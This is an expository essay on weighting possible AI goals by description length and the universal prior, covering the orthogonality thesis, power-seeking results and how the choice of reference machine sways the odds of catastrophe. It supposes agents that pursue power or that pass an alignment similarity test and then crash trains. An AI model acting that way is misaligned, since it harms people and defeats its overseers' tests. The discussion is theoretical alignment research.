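# Weighting possible goals by simplicity and description length

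## Description length and the idea of weighting goals by it

People often argue about what an artificial mind would want by starting from the vast number of possible minds. They reason that humans occupy a tiny part of this space and most of the other minds in it want nothing that humans value, so an arbitrary mind is probably alien. Weighting goals by description length is a proposal to amend this argument by assigning each possible goal a probability instead of counting the goals. The probability falls as the shortest computer program that states the goal gets longer. "Goal" here means what economists call a "utility function", a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

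Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, described human minds as a "small and fairly tight cluster" within the space of possible minds. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but someone comparing their brains might be unable to tell whose was whose. An artificial mind need not care about anything humans care about. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that if designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. A claim that every possible mind has some property then has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has it has that many chances to be true.

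These points show what is possible, but calling a design "probably alien" also requires a rule for how much each design counts. Equal weights would work only if the list of designs were finite. *The Universe of Minds*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), proves that it is infinite by taking a mind whose favourite number is N, copying it, changing the copy's favourite number to N+1, and repeating. The same method produces infinitely many goals. Equal weights on them cannot add up to 1, because any positive weight gives a total above 1 and a weight of zero gives a total of zero. Counting also cannot show whether the goals humans would welcome outnumber the ones they would not, since both lists are infinite and the proportion between them depends on the order in which the goals are counted.

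Some goals must therefore weigh more than others. Sufficiently long programs must have very little weight, because at most a thousand goals can have a probability of a thousandth or more, and only finitely many programs have any given length. This constraint is weak, since it allows the weight to rise with length up to any chosen point before it falls. The proposal instead halves the weight with each additional bit, starting from the first.

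### Goals as programs

The length of a goal is the length of the shortest program that expresses it. In the standard set-up, described in Arbital's *Random utility function*, the program takes a description of an outcome as input and returns a number. For an agent that wants paperclips, the program would count the paperclips in the description and return the count. The definition uses the shortest program because many programs return the same numbers for the same outcomes, since anyone can pad a program with instructions that do nothing.

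Length means the number of bits, the 0s and 1s that make up the program, on some fixed computer. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, call this computer the reference machine. It has to be universal, meaning that with a suitable program it can imitate any other computer. (The lengths depend on which universal machine one picks, up to a constant.)

The mathematics also requires every program to mark its own end. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses codes for four letters to illustrate the ambiguity that can otherwise arise. If A is 10, B is 110, C is 1 and D is 0, the message 110 could mean B, CA or CCD. If instead A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111, the message 0111010110 can only mean ADABC, and the reader knows that each letter is complete as soon as its last bit arrives. The second code works because no codeword is the beginning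 of another. The same condition applies to programs on the reference machine, which reads its input tape one bit at a time, in one direction. A string of bits counts as a program only if the machine halts having read the last bit and nothing beyond it.

If each codeword of L bits in the second code has a weight of 2^-L, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1. The sum never exceeds 1 for any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, a result known as Kraft's inequality. Each codeword can be read as a pattern of coin flips, with one flip per bit. A fraction 2^-L of all endless sequences of flips starts with a particular pattern of L flips, so 1/8 of them start with a particular pattern of three. Because no codeword is the beginning of another, no sequence starts with two different codewords. The fractions therefore never overlap and cannot add up to more than 1.

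The description length of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x. A string of a trillion 0s has a tiny K because a short loop prints it. The first ten billion digits of pi look patternless if one only counts how often each digit appears, and sending them at four bits a digit would take 40 billion bits, yet a program containing a formula for pi needs very few. Such strings are rare because there are too few short programs to produce many of them. Fewer than one in 1,024 of the strings of length n has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. For nearly all strings, the shortest program is little better than one that contains the whole string and an instruction to print it. That kind of program always exists, so K(x) is at most the length of x, plus the few bits needed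 to state that length, plus a constant.

Conditional description length, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine is given y. It can't exceed K(x) by more than a constant, because the program can ignore y, but it can be far smaller. For example, a program that counts paperclips has to specify what a paperclip is. If y contains that specification, the program only has to look it up and count. Bédard gives the chain rule that relates the two quantities. Up to a constant, the description length of a pair of objects is the description length of the first plus the conditional description length of the second given the shortest program for the first.

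### The universal prior

A "prior" is a probability that one assigns before seeing any evidence. Imagine a process that prints a hundred 1s in a row. If a fair coin chose each digit, this string would have a probability of 2^-100, about one in 10^30, as would any other string of a hundred binary digits. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, observe that nobody who saw the string would believe a fair coin had produced it. Some simple mechanism is a far more likely explanation. The universal prior accounts for this by using coin flips to choose a computer's input instead of its output.

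Take the reference machine and fill its input tape with the results of fair coin flips. The chance that the tape begins with one particular program of L bits is 2^-L. If the machine halts, it has output something. The universal prior of x, P(x), is the probability that this something is x. Several programs may output x, so their chances add:

P(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over every program p that outputs x,

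where |p| is the length of p. Short programs dominate the sum, since each extra bit is one more flip that has to come out right.

Without the rule that programs must mark their own ends, the sum would be infinite. Ray Solomonoff, who invented the prior, ran into this problem. Some programs print x and ignore whatever comes after their opening instructions. If every continuation counted as a separate program, there would be 2^n continuations of length n, each with weight 2^-n relative to the opening, so each length would add the same amount and the total would grow without limit. When programs mark their own ends, Kraft's inequality caps the sum over all outputs at 1. The sum is less than 1 because some tapes keep the machine running for ever, but this doesn't affect comparisons between outputs.

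The coding theorem, which Hutter and colleagues credit to Leonid Levin in 1974, ties the prior to description length. There is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

2^-K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ c × 2^-K(x).

The left half is immediate, since the weight of the shortest program for x is one of the terms in the sum. The right half is more surprising, because it means that even an enormous number of long programs for x can't together outweigh the shortest one by more than a fixed factor. The proof constructs a machine that runs all programs side by side and keeps a running total, for each output, of the weight of the programs that have produced it. Whenever the total for some x reaches a new power of two, the machine reserves for x a codeword of roughly matching length. Kraft's inequality guarantees that there are enough codewords. If P(x) is about 2^-50, then x ends up with a codeword of about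 51 bits, and that codeword, preceded by a fixed set of instructions for imitating the new machine, is a program for x on the reference machine.

Applied to goals, the theorem allows one to work with 2^-K and forget the sum. Suppose three goals have description lengths of 10, 20 and 100 bits. Their weights are about one in a thousand, one in a million, and one in 10^30. The odds between two goals depend only on the difference between their lengths:

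| Pair | Difference | Odds in favour of the shorter goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits against 20 bits | 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
| 20 bits against 100 bits | 80 bits | about 1.2 × 10^24 to 1 |
| 10 bits against 100 bits | 90 bits | about 1.2 × 10^27 to 1 |

The reliability of these odds depends on c. If c were 1,024, the true odds between the 10-bit and the 20-bit goal could be anywhere from even to about a million to one, so the figure in the first row would mean very little. The odds in the last row would be between 10^24 and 10^30 to one, which is overwhelming either way. A difference of a hundred bits is therefore very informative, even though a difference of a few bits is almost uninformative. The odds also apply only between individual goals. Comparing kinds of goal requires adding up the weights of all the goals of each kind, and it takes 2^90 different 100-bit goals to match the weight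 of a single 10-bit goal.

### Where the weighting came from

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the idea of weighting by simplicity to Solomonoff's 1964 paper *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference*, which was about predicting from past observations rather than about goals. Solomonoff's method keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, as Epicurus advised, and gives the simpler ones more weight, in the spirit of Occam's razor. Andrey Kolmogorov arrived at description length separately, through the study of information. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal* (2025) gives his 1965 definition as the minimal length of a program that generates a given string. Gregory Chaitin reached the same idea in 1966 through the study of randomness. In the mid-1970s, Levin and Chaitin introduced programs that mark their own ends.

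Legg and Hutter used the same weighting to define machine intelligence. They wanted to score an agent by how well it does across all computable environments, each of which sends the agent observations and rewards. There are infinitely many such environments, so a plain average does not exist. Legg and Hutter therefore weight each environment μ by 2^-K(μ), which halves the weight for each additional bit of description length, and define an agent's intelligence as the weighted sum of the total reward it can expect in each environment. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this definition because it excels in one environment, whose weight is small, and fails in many simpler ones, where even a crude program that records which actions have led to rewards would do better.

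They based these weights on Occam's razor. An agent that has seen the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, even though the polynomial 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. A test of intelligence should on average reward agents for guessing the simple continuation, so simple environments should get more weight. This argument is about guessing, and it does not support the claim that minds with simple goals are more common than minds with complicated ones.

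### What the weight can attach to

The formula 2^-K is the same whatever x stands for, and people discussing possible minds have applied it, or could apply it, to things that are easy to confuse with one another.

Description length can be used to weight goals by themselves. Arbital defines a random utility function as the output of a program U drawn with probability 2^-K(U), treated as what some agent wants. It presents this formula as a first draft, which might be revised to handle programs that never halt, to stop extremely simple programs from taking nearly all the probability, or to exclude goals that no physical agent could feasibly pursue. Arbital uses the distribution to state the thesis that human values are complex, and warns that a random utility function is not the goal of an agent chosen at random from those that actually exist. The weighting gives "a random goal" a precise meaning.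 Whether evolution, engineers or a training process produce goals in anything like those proportions is a separate, factual question. Bostrom claimed that an AI with a goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but he based this on what is easy to build, not on a theorem about random programs.

Weighting whole minds by description length gives different results from weighting goals alone. Yampolskiy treats a mind as software, and so as a string of bits, and proposes K as a measure of its design's complexity. Turning that measure into a probability takes one further step. By the chain rule, the length of a mind is roughly the length of everything in it except the goal, plus the length of the goal given the rest. A goal that takes 100 bits to state from scratch might take ten inside a mind that already contains most of the concepts involved, which would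 nearly eliminate odds of 10^27 to 1 against it. Weighting minds also covers those that weighting goals leaves out, such as minds with no final goals or with goals that change at random. But it requires a way to decide which strings are minds, whereas nearly any program that returns numbers can serve as a goal. Yampolskiy notes that Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for sorting programs by how they behave.

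Finally, one can weight hypotheses about which goal a given mind has. The mind and its goal already exist, and the weights describe an observer's uncertainty about that goal. This is closest to what Solomonoff intended, and evidence can overturn the weights. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 for a 10-bit goal over a 20-bit one, and then watches the agent make choices that are each twice as likely under the 20-bit goal. The odds are even after ten choices and 1,024 to 1 in favor of the 20-bit goal after twenty.

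Hutter and colleagues also report a bound on the prediction error of Solomonoff's method. If a computable process μ generates the data, the total expected squared error over an infinite run is at most about 0.35 times K(μ), or about 35 when K(μ) is 100 bits. This bound justifies a simplicity prior, meaning any distribution that favours shorter descriptions, as a starting point for someone who will go on to see data. It doesn't support using the same prior to estimate how common different kinds of mind are among possible minds, because no stream of data would correct that estimate if it started out wrong.

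### Why nobody can compute K

No program can calculate K(x) for every x. The proof adapts an old paradox about the smallest number that nobody can describe in fewer than a given number of words. Suppose a program could compute K. Then a second program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first whose description length exceeds a million bits. The second program consists of the first one, a few fixed instructions, and the number one million, which takes about 40 bits to write in a form that marks its own end. Together these take less than a million bits. If the first program is too long for that, a larger number can replace the million. The second program is therefore a description, in under a million bits, of a string whose shortest description is longer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

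One can approximate K(x) from above by running every program of up to i bits for i steps, then raising i by one and repeating indefinitely. The length of any program that halts with output x is an upper bound on K(x), and the lowest bound found so far eventually reaches the true value. But no general method can tell when it has reached that value, because a shorter program that is still running might yet halt and output x. For the same reason, one can approximate the universal prior only from below.

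Lower bounds on description length are harder to prove than upper bounds. Chaitin proved that every formal system of axioms has a threshold, roughly the length of the shortest program that lists the system's theorems, and that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a description length above it. Bédard supposes, for illustration, that the threshold for the standard axioms of mathematics is 5,000 bits. Nearly all strings of 6,000 bits would then have description lengths above the threshold, but mathematicians could not prove this for any particular string. Writing a short program for a goal therefore proves that the goal is simple, but someone who thinks a goal needs a million bits has no such proof and must argue from failed attempts at compression or from estimates of how much information the goal contains.

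## Which goals carry the weight under a universal prior

Fixing the reference machine gives every goal a definite weight. Nobody can compute these weights exactly, but we can prove a good deal about how they are spread between simple and complicated goals.

### Drawing a goal at random

According to Arbital's version of the thesis that human values are complex, if an agent's goal is drawn with probability proportional to 2^-K, then with very high probability the best outcome the agent could attain has almost no value. The agent would arrange matter into something morally equivalent to paperclips.

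Drawing goals by 2^-K favours those with a pattern, such as "the more of this, the better". Giving each outcome its own random value instead produces mostly goals with no short description. If a coin flip decides whether the agent likes each of 1,000 possible outcomes, nearly every resulting goal takes about 1,000 bits to state. The real world has so many outcomes that nobody could optimise for a goal produced this way, and Arbital excludes such goals from the definition.

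Arbital suggests three amendments to the formula, which affect the weights in different ways. One deals with programs that never halt. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and start counting paperclips only when it has found one. It specifies a goal only if such a number exists. Discarding programs that specify no goal doesn't change the relative weights of the rest, but nobody can compute the factor by which to rescale them. Bédard shows that the first n binary digits of the probability that a random program halts would be enough to determine whether each program of up to n bits halts, which no algorithm can do for all n. A program that specifies a goal must also return a number for every outcome, which is harder than halting once.

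Another amendment would stop a handful of extremely simple programs from taking almost all the probability. The shortest program that returns a number probably ignores the outcome and always returns 0. An agent with this goal is indifferent between all outcomes, so it has no best outcome to evaluate. Other very short programs, which are also goals only in a technical sense, might return the first bit of the outcome's description, or its length.

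The last amendment would require that an agent could feasibly pursue the goal. Stuart Armstrong sets a similar limit in *General Purpose Intelligence*, where he defends the orthogonality thesis only for goals "of feasible complexity". The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An agent could not function as an intelligent being if its goal took five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needed twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. The five-planet goal is too long, but the twenty-year goal might be a very short program that runs slowly, since description length doesn't include running time. A feasibility requirement can therefore rule out simple goals as well as complicated ones.

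### How much weight complicated goals have together

The formula gives each simple goal far more weight than each complicated one. Simple goals dominate in this sense, but complicated goals as a class still have non-negligible weight.

A toy prior shows how both facts can hold at once. Treat every string of at least 2 bits as a goal. Give the goals of length n a joint weight of 1/(n (log2 n)^2), and split it equally among the 2^n goals of that length. The weights add up to about 1.01, so dividing by 1.01 turns them into probabilities. Before this division, the joint weight is 1/2 for length 2, about 0.13 for length 3 and 1/16 for length 4. The 28 goals of these lengths have about 69% of the probability. Each 2-bit goal has about 12%, while each 20-bit goal has about 2.5 in a billion, so the odds between them are about 49 million to one. Yet the remaining probability thins out very slowly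 as the goals get longer:

| Goals longer than | Share of the probability |
|---|---|
| 4 bits | 31% |
| 100 bits | 10% |
| 1,000 bits | 7% |
| 1 million bits | 3.4% |
| 1 trillion bits | 1.7% |

The share of the prior's weight on goals with descriptions longer than a given length is roughly inversely proportional to the logarithm of that length. Squaring the length, for example from a million to a trillion, therefore only halves the share.

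The tail of the universal prior also shrinks slowly, so this result isn't just a product of the chosen formula. By contrast, a prior that gave all goals of length n a joint weight of 2^-n would leave practically nothing beyond a million bits. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) proves that the universal prior is at least as large, up to a constant factor, as any prior that a program can approximate from below. The proof builds a machine that randomly picks one of all the possible random processes and then imitates it. If this machine picks the toy prior with a probability of 2^-50, it gives every goal at least 2^-50 of its toy weight. This constant may be small, but it is the same at every length, so the tail of the universal prior can't shrink faster than the toy one. The survey also shows that an n-bit string has a description length of at most n + log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n, plus a constant.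 Raising 2 to the negative of this bound gives the toy weight of a single n-bit goal, up to a constant factor. For a million-bit string, the two logarithmic terms add about 29 bits.

The toy prior depends on a string's length when written out, but some long strings have short descriptions. A result about description length itself requires counting objects by their description length. The number of objects with a description length of at most n is 2^(n−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the description length of the number n.

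The number of objects with description length at most n is 2^(n−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For the lower bound, a program can begin with the shortest program for n. Running that part outputs n, and its length is K(n), so the machine can then read exactly n−K(n) more bits and print them. The whole program is n bits long, plus a constant for the fixed instructions, and the last part can take 2^(n−K(n)) different values. The upper bound comes from multiplying the number of objects with description length at most n by 2^-n. Over all n, these products sum to at most 2, and a program can approximate them from below. Each product is therefore at most a constant times the universal prior of n, which is about 2^-K(n), so the number of objects is at most a constant times 2^(n−K(n)).

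Each object with a description length near n has a weight of about 2^-n, and together these objects have a weight of about 2^-K(n). Their combined weight therefore depends on how hard the number n is to describe, and some enormous numbers are easy to describe. Bédard's example is a tower of k 2s, in which each 2 is the exponent of the one below. A short program turns k into the tower, so the tower's description length exceeds that of k by at most a constant. A tower of five 2s is a number with 19,729 digits, and no physical object could store a goal with that many bits. Yet the goals with description lengths near a tower of k 2s together have at least a fixed fraction of the weight of the goals with description lengths near k, and that fraction is the same for every k. Chaitin proved more generally that if f is any computable function for which the sum of 2^-f(n) converges, then K(n) is at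 most f(n) plus a constant. The combined weights 2^-K(n) therefore shrink no faster than the terms of any computable series with a finite sum.

These results are about strings, but they carry over to goals because every string x has a corresponding goal of making as many copies of x as possible, and the two description lengths differ by at most a constant. This correspondence also shows that most goals in the tail specify arbitrary detail that has no shorter description. Any particular complicated goal gets very little of the tail's weight. A million-bit statement of what humans want would have to share its class's small weight with something like 2^1,000,000 others.

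The amendments matter here, especially the removal of trivial goals. Removing goals of up to 4 bits from the toy prior raises the share of probability on goals longer than a million bits from 3.4% to 11%, and removing everything up to 100 bits raises it to a third. A limit on feasible length lowers that share, but the effect is weaker. Excluding goals of more than 10^15 bits, about 125 terabytes, removes only two fifths of the probability beyond a million bits.

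### What the acceptable goals weigh

An acceptable goal is one whose pursuit by a very powerful agent would lead to an outcome that humans would judge good. The total weight of such goals is a sum with one term for each, so it is at least as large as its largest term. If g is the simplest acceptable goal, then

total weight of acceptable goals ≥ 2^-K(g), up to a constant factor.

The length of a full statement of human values therefore doesn't determine how much weight acceptable goals get. Suppose, for illustration, that the full statement takes 10 million bits, but a cruder goal of 10,000 bits would also lead to an outcome humans would judge good. Acceptable goals together then weigh at least 2^-10,000, however long the full statement is.

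Whether any such shortcut exists is disputed. According to the entry *complexity of value*, an AI that directly wants simple things won't do acceptably right things in our universe. But this claim covers only solutions that are not "meta", where the AI's preferences have to be complete when its builders finish it and it can't learn more by looking at humans. A goal of finding out what humans want could be much shorter than a description of what they want. It would still have to specify what a human is and what counts as wanting, and the number of bits this takes would have to be estimated.

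The bound is only a floor. A great many long acceptable goals might add up to far more than the simplest one, just as long goals in general have real weight together. Levin (2014), in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements*, takes up this worry for sets of any kind. The simplest objects each have the highest probability, but the complicated ones could in principle swamp them in combination. Levin proved that for finite sets this happens only in what he calls "exotic" cases. Leaving out some smaller terms, the result is

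K(simplest member) ≤ −log2(total weight of the set) + I,

where I is the number of bits of information that the set contains about which programs halt. If the simplest acceptable goal takes 10,000 bits and I is 50, the acceptable goals together weigh somewhere between 2^-10,000 and about 2^-9,950. Levin holds that no process, natural or artificial, can generate a set for which I is large. *On the Conditional Complexity of Sets of Strings* (2019) puts the theorem in terms of members: a set that is not exotic has simple members with a large portion of its weight.

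This is consistent with the heavy tail. Goals with description lengths between one and two million bits have noticeable weight as a class, and none of them is simple, but the class is unusual in that nobody could pick out its members. To tell whether a string belongs to it, one has to know that no shorter program will ever print the string, which requires knowing which programs halt.

It's less clear whether the set of acceptable goals is exotic. Human judgement is a physical process, which suggests that any finite list of acceptable goals people could draw up would be ordinary in Levin's sense. The complete set may be exotic, because it depends on which programs return numbers and on what a very powerful agent would do with each of them, and no procedure can settle those questions for every program. The lower bound of 2^-K(g) holds whether or not the set is exotic.

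If the set is ordinary, Arbital's claim about random goals holds under weak assumptions. If the simplest acceptable goal took just 30 bits to specify, acceptable goals would have a weight of around one in a billion. But the same reasoning applies to nearly any specific kind of goal. A randomly drawn goal is almost certainly not about paperclips either, since paperclips also take many bits to specify. Without the amendments, the draw mostly produces trivial rules about bits. It is more informative to compare acceptable goals with the other goals that a capable agent could feasibly pursue, which requires knowing the lengths of both.

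The universal prior also gives a goal and its opposite, such as human values and their exact reverse, about the same weight, up to a constant factor. A program can compute the original goal and negate the result, which adds only a fixed number of bits. Armstrong describes a practical version, an "anti-agent" whose single goal is to frustrate the plans of some other agent.

### Weighting whole minds

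If one short search procedure can serve any goal, the bits outside the goal cancel when someone compares the weights of whole minds. Armstrong's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, weights the hypotheses by simplicity, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The method works with any reward signal. Suppose a procedure like this takes 10,000 bits. A mind that combines it with a 10-bit goal takes 10,010 bits, and one with a 100-bit goal takes 10,100. The odds favor the first mind by 2^90 to 1, the same as the odds between the two goals alone.

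AIXI is incomputable, and its computable variants need impractical amounts of computing power. A physically feasible mind would probably need a much longer search procedure, since the procedure would have to contain shortcuts and stored knowledge. This procedure might then differ from goal to goal. For example, the shortest feasible mind that plays superb chess could be far shorter than a general one and useless for anything else.

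Armstrong gives a reason to think that feasible minds could still share their machinery. Suppose someone could build an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level AI with some goal could use it to predict the result of each possible action, then choose the best. Giving the AI a different goal wouldn't change the oracle. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies this has to explain why the ability to predict should disappear when the goal changes. This is a good argument that general machinery is possible, but it doesn't show that general machinery is shorter than the specialised kind for any given goal, and the weights depend on that.

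Even shared machinery changes the odds if it contains concepts that shorten one goal more than another. Armstrong imagines taking the mind of a charity worker obsessed with saving lives in poorer countries and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips", an example he calls more speculative than his others. If it worked, each version of the mind would need only a pointer, a short reference to a concept it already stores. The two pointers might differ by a few bits or not at all, even if defining human life from scratch took vastly more bits than defining a paperclip. The search procedure therefore cancels out most cleanly when it contains no knowledge of the world, but such minds are the least feasible.

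Bostrom's remark about counting sand was about how much work the builders have to do, and that work grows with a goal's length much more slowly than the universal prior falls. Adding 20 bits to a goal makes it about a million times less probable under the prior, but 20 bits is less than three typed characters, which a programmer would hardly notice. Armstrong also points out that a specific team with specific goals in mind will build the first AIs, and it will probably aim at a narrow target in the space of goals. Bostrom's remark is a reason to expect some bias towards simple goals among hand-built AIs, particularly when nobody knows how to write the complicated ones. However, a bias as steep as 2^-K would require something like builders typing at random.

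### Goals with their rewards swapped around

Some well-known results about what most goals have in common rely on counting goals, so they may not hold when goals are weighted by 2^-K instead. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) considers an agent in a world with finitely many states, where a goal gives each state a reward. Permuting a goal means swapping which states get which rewards. The paper proves that in certain situations, for any goal, seeking power is optimal for most of its permutations, where power is roughly the ability to do well at a wide range of goals.

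For example, an agent can go left to state A, or go right and choose between states B and C. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. The highest reward is at A in two of these and at B or C in the other four, so going right is best for two thirds of the assignments. If there were 99 states to choose from on the right, going right would be best for 99% of the assignments.

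This treats all permutations as equally likely. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), acknowledges that what optimal behaviour "tends" to look like seems to depend on one's prior beliefs about the goal. One family of priors in the thesis draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, which makes all permutations equally likely. Arbital rules out this kind of draw for a random utility function. Under the universal prior, two permutations of the same goal can have very different weights. For example, a goal that rewards 1,000 numbered states in numerical order has a very short program, while a typical reshuffling of those states takes about 8,500 bits to specify.

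There is a limit to how much a permutation can cost, because a program for the permuted goal can relabel the states and then run the original goal:

K(permuted goal) ≤ K(goal) + K(permutation) + constant.

Suppose that swapping A and B takes 10 bits, including the constant. Every goal that favours A then has a partner that favours B and has at least 1/1,024 of its weight. In total, the goals that favour going right must therefore have at least 1/1,024 of the weight of those that favour going left. This preserves part of the original result, since the universal prior can't make power-seeking goals arbitrarily rare when the swap is simple. But the bound doesn't guarantee that these goals have most of the weight, and it allows the prior to favour going left by hundreds to one.

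Having more options on the right barely strengthens the guarantee. Each option has its own swap with A, and each swap contributes a term of 2^-K(swap) to the guarantee. By Kraft's inequality these terms add up to at most 1, however many options there are, so the guarantee under the universal prior never rises above a fixed constant. Counting permutations, by contrast, gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the right when it has 99 states, and the odds keep growing with the number of states. The guarantee is only a lower bound, and the true weight of the goals that favour going right may be much higher.

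Turner and co-authors also prove a version of the theorem for whole distributions over goals. They start from any bounded distribution, permute the states in every possible way, and compare how much power each option gives the agent under each resulting distribution. The option with more possibilities gives more power under at least as many of these distributions as the other option does. A universal prior restricted to bounded goals is one such distribution, but the theorem doesn't determine which option gives more power under any single distribution. That depends on which states the simplest programs reward, and so on how the reference machine encodes those states.

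## Whether any encoding is privileged

A goal has a description length, and so a weight under the universal prior, only relative to a chosen reference machine. Switching machines changes every description length by at most a constant, so defenders of the weighting usually argue that the choice hardly matters. But even a constant that is negligible when comparing long strings can greatly change the relative probabilities of goals, because each extra bit of description length halves a goal's weight.

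### The invariance theorem

Let K_U(x) be the description length of x on a universal machine U. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a string i that makes U simulate V. Given i followed by any program p, U outputs whatever V outputs when given p. Such a string exists because U is universal. Putting i in front of the shortest program for x on V gives a program for x on U, with length K_V(x) plus the length of i. The same i works for every x, so its length is the constant c. Swapping the two machines gives a bound in the other direction, with a second interpreter that may be much longer or shorter than the first.

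If an interpreter for machine V takes 1,000 bits on machine U, a string that takes a billion bits to describe on V takes at most a millionth more on U. But under the universal prior, adding c bits to one goal's description while another's stays the same changes the odds between them by a factor of 2^c. In the worst case, switching machines lengthens one description and shortens the other, so the possible change depends on the lengths of the interpreters in both directions. A 10-bit goal is about 10^27 times as probable as a 100-bit goal, but the invariance theorem guarantees that it is also more probable on another machine only if the two interpreters total fewer than 90 bits.

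*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) proves that for any finite set of hypotheses, the choice of language alone can produce any ordering of their probabilities. Suppose the goals are counting sand, making paperclips and helping humans flourish. A machine could output the first goal when its input is 0, the second when it is 10 and the third when it is 110. If the input starts with 111, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary program. This machine is universal, since any other output needs only three extra bits. The three goals have weights of at least 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and reassigning the codewords can put them in any other order.

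### A machine built to favour one goal

Dovetail Research, a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, encountered this problem in its 2026 paper *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. The paper models humans as assigning a value to each possible state of the world. Training gives an AI agent its own goal, and the developers can guarantee only that this goal passes some test of similarity to the human one. The agent then optimises the world for its goal without limit. The paper calls a goal catastrophic to a given degree if, for every starting point and every way of optimising, the expected value to humans ends up below a given level.

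The companion post, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, illustrates this with two trains approaching a junction. Humans give a value of 0.9 to letting both go straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to diverting one or the other, and 0 to diverting both, which causes a crash. An agent could agree with humans about the first three outcomes but give the crash a value of 1. If the test tolerates one disagreement in four, this agent passes and then crashes the trains.

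The theorems in the paper show that catastrophic goals can pass various tests, but not that training is likely to produce them. Estimating that likelihood requires a prior over the goals that pass, and a simplicity prior is an obvious candidate. The Dovetail researchers found that, with a simplicity prior, the choice of reference machine can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small.

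The construction starts with an ordinary universal machine U and one catastrophic goal that passes the test. The new machine reads its input one bit at a time. If it reads a 0 among the first k bits, it stops and outputs the catastrophic goal. If the first k bits are all 1s, it runs the rest of the input as U would.

The inputs 0, 10, 110 and so on, up to k−1 ones followed by a zero, therefore all produce the catastrophic goal. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1 − 2^-k. Everything else that U can output has to share the remaining 2^-k:

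| k | Weight of the chosen goal (at least) | Weight left for all other outputs (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 99.90% | 0.10% |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |

Suppose a new machine runs any program for U that has k ones in front of it, and outputs one chosen goal on every other input. The new machine is universal because it can still run every program for U. With k = 10, no description is more than 10 bits longer than it was on U, but a catastrophic chosen goal has over 99.9% of the weight. If that goal passes the training test, removing the goals that fail can only raise its share. Replacing it with a benign goal that also passes reduces the probability of catastrophe to less than 0.1%. Both versions give a universal prior. So if a test admits at least one goal of each kind, the assumption that training follows some simplicity prior puts no limit on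 the probability of catastrophe in either direction.

However, the figure of 10 bits applies in only one direction. An interpreter that lets U imitate the new machine must contain the chosen goal, because the new machine outputs that goal when given the single bit 0. The interpreter can therefore be at most one bit shorter than the goal's description length on U. If a machine is rigged in favour of a million-bit goal, U needs an interpreter of about a million bits or more to imitate it. Some attempts to single out a natural machine rely on this asymmetry.

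### Agents that act on a universal prior

The invariance theorem is much more useful for prediction. The bound on the errors of Solomonoff's method is proportional to description length, so changing the machine changes the bound by only a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that nobody knows of a similar theorem for AIXI, the idealised agent that weights all computable environments by simplicity, and argue that there can't be one.

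Their main example is what they call a dogmatic prior. It can be built around any computable policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in every situation. The prior favors an environment that behaves exactly like the agent's usual mixture of environments until the agent first deviates from the policy, and then gives zero reward forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent considers this environment 100 times as likely as the usual mixture, the expected reward for deviating is below 0.01. The agent will follow the policy whenever the policy offers more than that, even if something far better is available.

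No amount of experience corrects the agent's behavior, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions as long as it obeys. For example, an agent might earn a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can hold it to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem, because a threat about later rewards can't influence it.

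This also undermines the measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter defined by weighting environments. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, some universal prior gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Even a policy of doing nothing can therefore rank as almost maximally intelligent, while AIXI scores close to the minimum if it uses the wrong universal Turing machine.

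Pareto optimality judges agents without weighting environments, but it rules out no policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this standard across all computable environments, because for any policy there are environments that reward its choices and punish the alternatives. Adding weights makes the result depend on the machine used to define them.

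### Whether evidence makes the choice irrelevant

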